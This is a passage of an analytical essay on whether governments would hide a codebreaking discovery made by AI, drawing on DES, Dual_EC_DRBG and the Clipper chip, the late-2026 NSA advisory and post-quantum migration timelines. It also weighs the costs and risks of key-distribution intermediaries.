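The US Department of War has ruled out both technologies for most new purposes. Its memo of 18 November 2025, *Preparing for Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, forbids the department's components to test, buy or use QKD for security without an exception. It also requires them to replace systems that distribute symmetric keys with post-quantum public-key algorithms by the end of 2030, or 2031 for some registered products. They must immediately stop testing or buying commercial versions of these systems, which would include products like DSKE, for quantum resistance.

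This is significant evidence against Pimpale's kind of infrastructure, since the department takes secrecy seriously. But the memo is about the threat from quantum computers, and it rests on the assumption that the new public-key algorithms are sound, which Pimpale questions. It also exempts symmetric distribution systems in use before 2010, and keys that the NSA's own management system delivers to Type 1 devices, the equipment approved for classified traffic. The department therefore still relies on secret keys delivered in advance for some of its most sensitive communications.

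## Would a break be kept secret, and would governments gain from it?

Pimpale fears that people might not find out they need a substitute for public-key encryption, because an intelligence agency that learned of a break would keep quiet about it and might make an AI lab do the same. If the public did find out, he argues, strangers would depend on intermediaries that could decrypt their messages, and governments could order the intermediaries to do so. In AI Frontiers, he compares this to the Clipper chip, a US government scheme from the 1990s for decrypting telephone calls.

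Governments would gain from a break whether it was secret or public. A secret break would let an agency read traffic that people believed was private, without needing a court order or a company's help. After a public break, the agency would have to go through the intermediaries, which could object, and users would know the risk.

### What agencies have hidden before

Pimpale writes that agencies have tended to keep broken algorithms to themselves, but he gives no examples. Differential cryptanalysis is probably the best example. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher from 1977, with advice from the NSA. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers of this type. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has them encrypted, and looks at how the results differ. Suppose a cipher only added a secret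 number, the key, to each message. With the key 100, the messages 3 and 8 would become 103 and 108, and with the key 200, they would become 203 and 208. The difference is 5 whatever the key is, so the attacker can predict it without knowing the key. Real ciphers use lookup tables to break up such patterns, but any pattern that remains can help an attacker find the key.

IBM strengthened the tables in DES against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, said nothing about it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that IBM had designed DES to resist the attack and had stayed silent because publication would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

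So a company and an agency kept a powerful technique secret for 16 years. During that time, other designers produced ciphers that the technique could break, such as FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987. But DES users were not exposed, because IBM had already protected DES against the technique. Pimpale worries instead about an agency that learns of a weakness in a standard and leaves it unfixed.

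GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did not publicly acknowledge its discovery of public-key encryption until 1997. James Ellis worked out around 1970 that strangers could in principle communicate securely without sharing a key first. His colleague Clifford Cocks found what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman method soon afterwards. This was a way to make codes rather than break them, so it isn't direct evidence that a break would be hidden, but it shows that an agency can keep important mathematics secret for more than two decades. It also shows that such a secret can lose its value quickly, since academics had published both methods by 1978.

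Dual_EC_DRBG comes closer to what Pimpale fears. It was a random number generator, a tool that devices use to produce keys, and NIST standardised it in 2006 with the NSA's support. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knew a secret number linking the points could predict the generator's output after seeing a little of it. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and dropped it the following year.

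Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew the secret number, though many cryptographers believe it did. If so, the agency was willing to leave Americans with an insecure tool. But it would have planted this weakness itself rather than discovered a flaw in trusted mathematics. Outsiders also spotted the danger within about a year. Some products kept using the generator for another six years, so a public warning without proof may not be enough to make people act.

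The NSA has also disclosed weaknesses. In 1993 the US government published a hash function designed by the NSA, and the agency soon had it replaced with a slightly altered version, SHA-1. The NSA said the change corrected a flaw but did not describe it. In 1998 the French researchers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original that did not work on SHA-1. In 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about an error in the way Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates, and then publicly acknowledged doing so. In both cases a fix was available, and the US government used the affected technology.

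The historical record probably understates how much agencies hide, because it includes only the secrets that came out. If an agency broke a cipher in 1985 and has told nobody since, that case is missing from the record.

Pimpale doesn't explain how a government would swear an AI lab to secrecy. In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had tried to patent a cipher device, but protests followed and the government lifted the order within months. A lab that depends on government contracts and security clearances would be easier to persuade than a professor. It might agree to secrecy without an order, as IBM did.

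### November and December 2026

The events of late 2026 allow a more direct test. On 16 November, Anthropic shared its results on structured lattices with outside cryptographers, two weeks before publishing them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic also showed the results to the US government before publication.

On 27 November, three days before Anthropic's papers appeared, Scott Aaronson wrote that he had "specific information" that AI labs would soon release a major theoretical advance in codebreaking, and that it would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. The papers fit that description. He also passed on rumours, without vouching for them, of further breaks that would be dangerous if they were real. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) describes these as cryptography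 "bombshells" that the labs were sitting on. Nothing published confirms the rumours.

The next day the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote that it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate practical threat. It added that no public information supported the rumours of a fast factoring method, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group': 21 Cryptographers Form Review Group*. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet company Ledger, predicted that no ordinary computer would ever break RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes in use.

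The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which later gave a reassuring assessment of the lattice results, put up its website that weekend. Its members, who include Matthew Green, Ryan Williams and Dan Boneh of Stanford University, all serve in a personal capacity. The group advises on how to prepare for a break, disclose it and tell the people affected. Steve Weis of Anthropic posted a link to the site at about 3:30 a.m. US Eastern time on Sunday 29 November. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and some readers had concluded that Anthropic was about to announce something big. Weis replied that the group was independent and he had not meant to hint at anything, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

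Anthropic published the lattice papers on Monday 30 November, and for two days they seemed a possible explanation for all the talk. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director, issued a joint statement. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quotes its main sentence, in which the agencies said that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

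The statement does not name the companies or the cryptography. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, but would not say who had made it (Hindustan Times carries the story as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also said that the published lattice work was separate, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

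On the same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its guidance lists several widely used methods for them to find and remove. As Matishak and Martin point out, the guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened those methods, and none of them had been approved for such networks. Treating the list as a clue to the undisclosed discovery would therefore be a mistake.

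Eight companies said that evening that they strongly supported the government's guidance and were helping organisations to carry it out: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal," but added that he couldn't yet give all the details (WPXI, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). He also wrote that the researchers had acted responsibly and that there was time (Kelley, 2026, *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

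Officials elsewhere said little more. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Richard Horne, head of the British centre, said the warning strengthened the case for organisations with sensitive data to move faster, but that he recommended a measured approach. There was a request in Congress for a classified briefing, which would inform some legislators but not the public.

### How well did the prediction hold up?

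The details went to the government and at least one other company, as Pimpale expected, and the public didn't get them. But he also thought the public might never learn that anything was wrong, and the agencies he expected to hide the problem announced it themselves. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto reports that Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" and that it had surprised him.

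This is evidence against the strong version of his claim, but from a much milder case than the one he has in mind. The agencies say the discoveries don't pose an immediate and widespread threat. A general break would be worth far more to a spy, and an agency could announce a modest weakness while hiding a serious one. Outsiders also can't check when the agencies first heard about the discoveries, or whether the public statement mentions everything the companies told them.

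There are other reasons to think a break would be harder to keep secret now than in 1974. IBM's designers worked in a field with few outside experts. Today several rival companies have models that can do this kind of mathematics, and they sometimes find the same thing at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day. Aaronson's first claim also suggests that news of unpublished results leaks out of the labs, or at least reaches well-connected academics.

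American intelligence officials have long used the phrase "nobody but us" for weaknesses that they can exploit and their rivals can't. An agency has good reason to keep such a weakness secret, but much less reason if a rival is likely to find it within a year, because its own country's government, banks and armed forces use the same encryption. In its December advisory, the NSA warned that adversaries were already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later. If it believes that, it has reason to expect that hiding a break would put American secrets at risk as well as foreign ones.

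An agency whose own country had already stopped using the broken method would have different incentives, because it could read everybody else's messages and lose nothing. The NSA's most sensitive customers already receive some secret keys in advance, so a break of public-key encryption would hurt them less than it would hurt the public. Pimpale's prediction is therefore most plausible if the break comes after governments have protected themselves but before everyone else has.

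### The case for delay, and its limits

Even people who dislike official secrecy usually accept some delay when a flaw puts users in danger. In October 2026, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software for running Bitcoin. The developers confirmed it and released fixes before telling the public, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. If they had published first, attackers could have used the bug immediately.

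A mathematical break is harder to handle in this way. Developers can repair a program in days or weeks, but replacing an algorithm everywhere can take more than a decade. A secret is unlikely to last that long when several companies have similar models. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hackers, so any codebreaking methods they keep on their own computers might also be stolen.

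Delaying publication of a break gives a bank time to replace its signature keys, but it can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Those stay private only until someone with a copy learns the method, so publishing it, however carefully, would expose them. This is the strongest reason to withhold the details of a practical break even after replacements are in place. It doesn't justify hiding that a break exists, because users who know can at least stop sending secrets through the broken system.

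In the weeks before 2 December, the Ethereum Foundation doubled its protocol security team and called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computing. Developers working on Zcash, another cryptocurrency, urged users to abandon one of its older privacy features sooner. Both groups were acting on partial knowledge and had to guess which schemes were in danger, though their decisions may have been sensible.

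Chris Peikert, a University of Michigan cryptographer and a member of the review group, had already warned about this in an opinion article on 20 November. He argued that uncertainty about AI's performance against common schemes "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and could push people to abandon sound ones. He asked the labs to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to use them properly, and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones.

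Peikert's proposal is risky because giving more people access to the best models means more people could find a break and misuse it. But it would also help people catch mistakes in claimed attacks, which are often wrong and are harder to check in secret. When Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems in 2024, two outsiders found the mistake within eight days because they could read the paper. If Chen had given the algorithm only to a government, a few officials and their advisers would have had to find the mistake themselves. Similarly, the companies and agencies may have thoroughly checked the discoveries announced in December, but nobody else can check them.

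Secrecy also means that only some users are informed. Cloudflare's chief executive has had a briefing, but a small competing web-hosting company presumably has not. The administration says it will give providers of critical infrastructure the information they need to upgrade, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, but the joint statement sets no timetable. The review group might provide a fairer channel, though its website didn't at first explain how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had formal authority.

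Google tried a compromise in the spring of 2026, when it found a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic curves with fewer resources. It published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. As extrasmall0 explains in *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, readers could confirm that Google had a quantum circuit of the stated size without learning how the circuit worked. Aaronson said nobody had announced a mathematical result this way before.

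Even more simply, a lab with a practical attack on a public challenge number could publish the factors. Either approach would let outsiders verify a break without receiving the attack. But both reveal which scheme is vulnerable, so attackers would know where to aim their own models. That may be why the agencies named no schemes in December. But organisations need to know which schemes are vulnerable to choose what to replace first.

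### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It was meant for telephones, and it encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified cipher that the NSA had designed. The government wanted to give people strong encryption that the police could still get through. The system worked in five steps:

1. The two telephones agreed on an 80-bit session key, for example by the Diffie–Hellman method.
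2. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with a second key, unique to that chip. It sent this copy with the call, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
3. Investigators who had recorded the call used a key common to all the chips to read the serial number.
4. With legal authorisation, they obtained the two halves of the chip's unique key. NIST held one half and an office of the Treasury Department held the other.
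5. They combined the halves, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

Pimpale says only that the government held the key. He leaves out that the key was split into two halves, each useless alone. This matters a little, because Clipper already used a simple form of the key splitting that he recommends. The split reassured few of the scheme's critics, since the same government held both halves.

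In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that people could use the encryption without letting the police read their messages. A receiving chip decrypted a message only if the accompanying checksum was correct, but a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A sender could replace the encrypted session key with random data, trying different data until the checksum was accepted. This took about 42 minutes on the hardware Blaze tested, which is too long for a telephone call but acceptable for an important file. The recipient could then read the message, but investigators would find only meaningless data in place of the session key.

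Clipper was effectively dead by 1996, and it would probably have failed even without Blaze's work. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone the US government could listen in on, and hardly anyone outside government bought one. People who wanted encryption could already download PGP, a free program based on RSA that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991.

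### Would intermediaries bring it back?

Pimpale is right that an intermediary would give governments the kind of access that Clipper was meant to give them. But his comparison is too mild in one respect, because Clipper was voluntary and anyone who distrusted it could use other encryption, an option strangers would not have in Minicrypt. For example, an employee who wants to send evidence of fraud to a journalist she has never met can look up the journalist's public key today. In Minicrypt she would have to meet the journalist, find a friend they both trusted, or send the evidence through an intermediary that the government might control.

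People who already know each other could exchange a key in person, so no intermediary could read their messages. Criminal gangs would do this, so governments might gain less access to their most important targets than to ordinary people. Websites and their customers could also use the intermediary only once. A government that wanted permanent access would have to ban these arrangements and enforce the ban on free software, which is roughly the problem that defeated Clipper.

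Past messages would also be safer than under Clipper, if the providers were honest. A Clipper chip's unique key never changed, so investigators who obtained it could decrypt every recorded call on that telephone, including those from years earlier. Providers that erased their random numbers after each use would have nothing to hand over for old conversations. But a court could order them to start keeping the numbers, and a legislature could require all providers to keep them for a year.

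Pimpale proposes spreading the providers across several countries. This would work well against an ordinary court order, but poorly against a government that acts in secret. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries during the twentieth century, partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines. If an agency secretly owned three of five providers, users would have no better way to find out than Crypto AG's customers did.

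A government could also choose the providers openly, for example by requiring every browser sold in the country to use five domestic ones. The three-of-five rule would then be no obstacle to it.

Pimpale also calls the intermediary a "natural chokepoint" for identity checks, age verification and the removal of unwanted users. At present a reader needs no certificate or account to open an encrypted page, because only the website has to prove who it is. In Pimpale's substitute the reader needs an account too, and the intermediary learns the name of every website for which it supplies a key. It could therefore refuse to connect anyone under 18 to any gambling site, whereas today each site has to carry out its own check. It could also cut a person off from secure communication with every new website, while a social network can ban people only from itself.

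The mathematics does not make any of this inevitable. A provider could sell sealed cards of random numbers for cash without asking who bought them, as shops in some countries do with SIM cards. But many other countries require identification to buy a SIM card, and they would probably require it for these cards too. Legislators could also forbid providers from refusing customers, as they have often done with telephone companies.

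Splitting the job among providers also gives users some protection against being cut off. If a user needs any three of five providers, at least three have to refuse before the user loses access. Pimpale's threshold of three out of five protects equally against surveillance and exclusion. A lower threshold would make exclusion harder but surveillance easier, and a higher one would do the reverse.

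Together, his two political claims suggest a danger that he doesn't discuss. If browsers already supported the intermediaries, a government could announce that a classified discovery had made public-key encryption unsafe and urge everyone to switch to a system it could monitor more easily. Nobody outside the government could check whether the discovery was real. In December 2026, the agencies recommended better public-key algorithms, not intermediaries. Still, after Dual_EC_DRBG, people would have good reason to ask for proof of such a discovery before switching.

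## Is faster replacement enough, or is new infrastructure needed now?

Pimpale's fallback argument requires only that flaws in individual schemes appear faster than engineers can replace them, even if no attack breaks public-key encryption as a whole. In AI Frontiers, he uses NIST's estimate that replacement takes 10 to 20 years.

The estimate comes from NIST's plan for the post-quantum transition, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. In it, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) wrote that going "from algorithm standardization to full integration" can take that long. Companies have to build the algorithm into their products, and customers have to buy those products and connect them to their other systems.

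Pimpale treats this estimate as the time between a break and its repair, but NIST measured the time from when a standard is ready until the slowest systems have switched. The estimate may therefore be too low for a sudden break that comes before any replacement has a standard, because people would have to choose one first. The US government spent ten years on its current post-quantum standards, according to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). But the estimate may be too high for the typical web user, because most users switch long before the slowest systems do.

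### A model of breaks and repairs

Suppose a scheme lasts 30 years on average before somebody breaks it, and people then take T years to replace it. Attackers can read new traffic for T years out of every T + 30, which is one third of the time if T is 15 and one eleventh if T is 3.

A hybrid scheme combines two schemes so that an attacker must break both. With a 15-year replacement time, each scheme is broken 1/3 of the time. If breaks in the two are independent, both are broken at once 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time. Adding a second scheme therefore helps almost as much as cutting the replacement time from 15 years to three.

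The 30-year period is only an illustration, and AI could make it much shorter. The table shows how much of the time attackers could read new traffic.

| Average life of a scheme | One scheme, 15 years to replace | One scheme, 3 years to replace | Hybrid, 15 years to replace | Hybrid, 3 years to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 33% | 9% | 11% | 1% |
| 10 years | 60% | 23% | 36% | 5% |
| 3 years | 83% | 50% | 69% | 25% |

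Pimpale's fallback argument holds if schemes last only three years, because even a hybrid with fast replacement would then fail a quarter of the time. If schemes last 30 years, it holds only for people who rely on a single scheme and replace it slowly. Pimpale doesn't mention hybrids, although many browsers already use them.

The history of widely used schemes is closer to the top row. RSA and Diffie–Hellman are almost 50 years old, and nobody has published a practical attack on either at the recommended key lengths. Contest entries have fared much worse, but few people ever depended on them. Nobody knows whether AI will cause widely used schemes to be broken more often over the next 30 years.

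The model also assumes that everybody learns of a break at once. If an agency kept a break secret for ten years, users wouldn't know to start replacing the encryption until those ten years had passed. A three-year replacement would then leave them exposed for 13 years in total, and attackers could read new traffic 30% of the time instead of 9%.

### Breaks that come together

Hybrids help less if one discovery can break both schemes. With a 15-year replacement time, the true figure would lie between one ninth and one third. In the extreme case, where the two schemes always break together, a hybrid is no better than a single scheme. Pimpale's general break is this extreme case, and it would defeat any combination of public-key schemes.

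Closely related schemes are the most likely to be broken together. Daniel Bernstein argues on his blog, cr.yp.to, that attacks have damaged ideal lattices so badly that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation for security. Bernstein helped design a rival scheme, Classic McEliece. Ideal lattices have the strongest form of the extra symmetry that makes lattice schemes fast. ML-KEM uses a looser form, so his criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But anyone who accepts even part of his argument should expect little extra security from pairing ML-KEM with another structured-lattice scheme.

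The usual hybrid on the web combines ML-KEM with X25519, a version of Diffie–Hellman on an elliptic curve. This is a better pair because the two schemes rest on very different mathematics, so a new attack on lattices would probably leave X25519 intact. In the procedure Vought describes, the browser sends one public value for each scheme, and the server answers with its own. Both sides compute two shared secrets, join them and derive the session keys from the result.

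But a large quantum computer would break the X25519 half, leaving the user dependent on ML-KEM alone. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince of Cloudflare has already advised people to assume that systems using RSA or elliptic curves could be vulnerable. The US agencies, however, named no scheme in their warning of 2 December. To have two layers of protection against a quantum computer, users would need to combine a lattice-based scheme with a different kind, such as a code-based scheme.

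### Recorded traffic

Replacing an encryption scheme does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Suppose a break is equally likely in every year and comes after 30 years on average. If a message has to stay private for ten years, there is a 28% chance that its encryption will be broken within that time, however fast engineers react. For a message that has to stay private for 30 years, the chance is 63%.

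Hybrids help here. If the two schemes are independent, the chance that both are broken in time is about 8% for the ten-year message and 40% for the 30-year one. Even an organisation that can replace its algorithms overnight therefore has good reason to use a hybrid for medical records or diplomatic cables.

### How fast is replacement going?

The move to post-quantum cryptography is a large test of how quickly encryption can be replaced. President Trump set the main US deadlines on 22 June 2026 in Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. Two days later Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, sent agencies detailed instructions in memorandum M-26-15. His instructions don't cover national security systems, such as military command networks and systems that hold classified information. The NSA had already set a separate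 schedule for those.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems must support the NSA's post-quantum algorithms |
| End of 2027 | NIST must finish a trial migration on some of its own systems |
| End of 2030 | The most important civilian federal systems must use post-quantum key agreement |
| End of 2030 | National security systems must stop using equipment that can't support the NSA's algorithms |
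| End of 2031 | The most important civilian federal systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Agencies should finish migrating everything else |

The order also gives the council that writes federal purchasing rules until 19 December 2026 to propose requiring certain private contractors to follow NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so the US government is allowing about six years for its most important systems and eleven for the rest. Both periods are near or below the bottom of NIST's historical range. In the final version of its plan, published on 27 October 2026, NIST wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin" (The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*, 2026). On 3 December it promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms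 but gave no dates (Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the work by 2035.

Agencies may miss these deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 24 agencies and found that none had fully done all three of the following: list their vulnerable cryptography, estimate the cost of replacing it and test the new algorithms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*. The auditors blamed a lack of expertise and planning. They sent the original report to the agencies in September 2025 and made it public in October 2026, so some agencies may have caught up since.

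The web has moved much faster. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for all the websites it serves in 2022, but a connection uses it only if the visitor's browser also supports it. The share of traffic using it rose from 29% to 52% in 2025, according to BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks shaped the internet* (2025). Cloudflare (2026) put it at over 65% of human traffic in April. By early December it was 73% of browser connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. The share took about three years to reach half, and its growth now seems to be slowing.

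The 73% figure overstates the protection because it covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often fetches the page from the website's own computer, the origin server, over a second connection. Only 18% of origin servers support post-quantum key agreement. Traffic recorded on the second connection could therefore often be protected only by the old encryption, although busy sites may be better prepared than the average server.

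Signatures are further behind. Even the 73% of connections still use older certificates to prove the website's identity, partly because ordinary post-quantum certificates are large. A connection that uses them exchanges about 15 kilobytes of data. Cloudflare plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead, which shrink the proof by using hash trees like the one Merkle invented for signatures. It hopes to be ready to issue them in early 2027. On 3 December it also brought forward its deadline for completing the whole transition, from 2029 to 2027.

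No single value of T fits every system. A browser maker can update most of its users in weeks, while a hospital scanner or a factory controller may run for 20 years. Some devices can't change the code that checks software signatures once they leave the factory, so their makers have to build in post-quantum signatures from the start, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Pimpale's figure of 10 to 20 years is realistic for such devices but not for the messaging apps and web browsers he mainly writes about.

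### What cryptographers and governments recommend

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre all advise continuing the post-quantum transition. The review group says the older systems are in more danger, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources than Anthropic's new lattice algorithm needs (Infosecurity Magazine). The company Oratomic estimated in spring 2026 that P-256, a common elliptic curve, could be broken with about 10,000 qubits, a tiny fraction of what the lattice algorithm would need.

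The review group also recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, standardising a wider range of designs, and building systems that can replace an algorithm quickly.

The NSA already requires US national security systems to use ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the largest versions of the two standards, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Larger keys protect against small improvements in attacks, which are the most common kind, but they would do little against the truly efficient attack Pimpale has in mind.

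A wider range of designs would make it less likely that they all fail at once. NIST chose the code-based HQC as a backup to ML-KEM in 2025 (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*), but Vought's instructions of June 2026 still list it among future standards. If somebody broke ML-KEM tomorrow, most organisations would have no approved post-quantum replacement to install. Finishing the HQC standard would be one of the cheapest ways to speed up recovery from such a break.

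The ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it is known as crypto-agility. NIST (2025) includes in its definition that security and normal operations must continue during the change. Vought recommends several ways to achieve it:

- Administrators choose the algorithm in a settings file, so they can change it without waiting for new software.
- Programs share a common cryptographic library instead of each containing its own code. Cloudflare notes that some servers can gain post-quantum support just by upgrading such a library.
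- Two devices compare the algorithms they support and pick one that both accept. Each must refuse broken algorithms, or an attacker could interfere with the exchange and trick them into using one.
- Machines that create and store keys can handle several kinds of key.

MeriTalk reports that the NSA also says devices need spare memory and processing power, because the next algorithm may be larger. The spare capacity makes equipment more expensive to buy, but it costs much less than replacing the equipment later.

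The US government is more wary of hybrids than the review group is. Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", and NIST also wants them to be temporary, because they are complex and expensive and may introduce security flaws. The review group encourages them without calling them temporary. The government's concern is reasonable for an agency with thousands of old systems, since every extra component can contain bugs. But the main argument for dropping hybrids is that quantum computers will make the older half worthless. If the danger is that AI finds a flaw in lattice cryptography, the older half is worth keeping, and by the model's estimate it could cut exposure by two thirds or more.

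Pimpale instead recommends a standard way to distribute keys without any public-key encryption, with support in browsers and operating systems and rules for the intermediaries. US policy discourages this. Vought tells civilian agencies that symmetric-key-based protocols "should also be avoided", but gives no reason. The line appears directly below a list of algorithms that quantum computers could break, although symmetric encryption with long keys isn't one of them. Vought wrote this more than two months before Pimpale's essay appeared, so he wasn't responding to it. Like the Department of War, which bans such systems, Vought assumes that the new public-key algorithms will remain secure.

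### Is this a good time for AI to attack encryption?

Matthew Green thinks faster replacement is enough, because the world is replacing its public-key algorithms anyway. He made this point in Cryptography Engineering six weeks before Pimpale's essay, when many of the candidate replacements were still under review, so people could reject the weak ones before relying on them.

Anthropic's attack on HAWK supports Pimpale's argument. It came while HAWK was still a candidate, so the designers could withdraw the scheme without anyone having to change a device. Ten years later, HAWK might have been in millions of phones. Changing plans is also cheaper during the transition, because organisations are already listing their cryptography and buying new equipment.

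His argument is weaker for key agreement. NIST standardised ML-KEM in 2024, and most browser connections to Cloudflare now use it, so a serious flaw found in 2027 would affect a scheme already in use. Users would have some protection because most of these connections also use X25519 during the transition. That protection will end if people drop X25519 in the 2030s, as NIST intends, so on this view the most dangerous time is after the transition, when everybody depends on one scheme.

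Green makes an exception for Minicrypt, so he and Pimpale don't contradict each other. Green describes what happens if some public-key schemes are sound, and Pimpale wants a plan in case none are. They disagree about how much attention the second case deserves.

### What would it cost to build the substitute now?

Pimpale doesn't estimate the cost of his plan, which varies greatly between its parts. Writing a standard takes a few dozen specialists several years. Adding it to browsers costs more, and the code would need maintenance even if nobody used it, since neglected code tends to contain security flaws. The most expensive part would be delivering a first secret to every user. If five billion people each needed five cards from different providers, and each card cost $2 to make and deliver, the cards alone would cost $50 billion.

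The more a part costs, the more likely a break has to be to justify it. Suppose, for illustration, that being prepared would save the world $1 trillion if a general break came. Spending $50 million on a standard would then be worthwhile if the chance of a break were more than 1 in 20,000, while spending $50 billion on cards would require a chance of more than 1 in 20. Someone who thinks a general break is very unlikely could therefore support the standard and oppose the cards.

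But a standard without the cards would not give people the ready-to-use system Pimpale hopes for, because delivering billions of secrets would take years. Providers could send the secrets over the internet today, protected by current encryption, but anyone who recorded the delivery could recover them if that encryption were later broken. A cheaper way might be to put the secrets in new phones and computers at the factory, so that most people would receive them when they replaced their devices. The providers would then have to trust the manufacturers not to keep copies.

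Money and attention spent on the substitute could not go to more immediate problems. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even when it is bad. He said they exploit mistakes in how programs use it, and he considers AI exceptionally good at finding those mistakes. A small company would gain more from installing security updates than from preparing for Minicrypt. This objection is weaker against writing a standard, because the people who would write it don't update small companies' computers.

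### Standby system or extra lock?

A system that stays switched off until a break becomes public would not help in the case Pimpale fears most, where an agency finds a break and tells nobody, because nobody else would know to switch the system on. It also would not protect encrypted traffic recorded before it was switched on.

Both problems would be smaller if people used the new system immediately, as a third component of a hybrid. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol behind HTTPS, already lets two parties mix a key they already share into their session keys. A browser could get such a key through three of five intermediaries and combine it with the results from X25519 and ML-KEM. An eavesdropper would then have to break both public-key schemes and obtain the intermediaries' key. The intermediaries would also have to break both schemes to read the traffic.

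This design would also weaken the objection that the substitute gives governments too much power. As long as public-key encryption remained secure, a court order to all five providers would not reveal the contents of any message. But the providers would still learn who was contacting whom, and an outage at three of them could interrupt connections unless browsers were allowed to proceed without the extra key. These drawbacks would be hard to justify for everyday browsing, such as reading a newspaper, but easier to justify for banks, hospitals and government offices, which exchange data with fewer partners and need to keep some of it private for decades.

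Pimpale argues that a system built early could protect privacy better than one rushed out after a break. He is probably right about the technical design, since engineers in an emergency would be tempted to make one large company the only intermediary. The political effect is less certain. A government could use the intermediaries for other purposes, such as checking ages, without waiting for a break, and could later remove the public-key half of the hybrid. A protocol that is written but not deployed carries much less of this risk than five operating companies with a list of every internet user.

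Somebody would also have to pay the providers. A company with no customers for 20 years will either close or look for money elsewhere, most obviously from governments. Providers that depended on government money would be less likely to resist government demands. Selling extra protection to banks and hospitals would give the providers an independent income and keep the system in working order.

### When should people switch?

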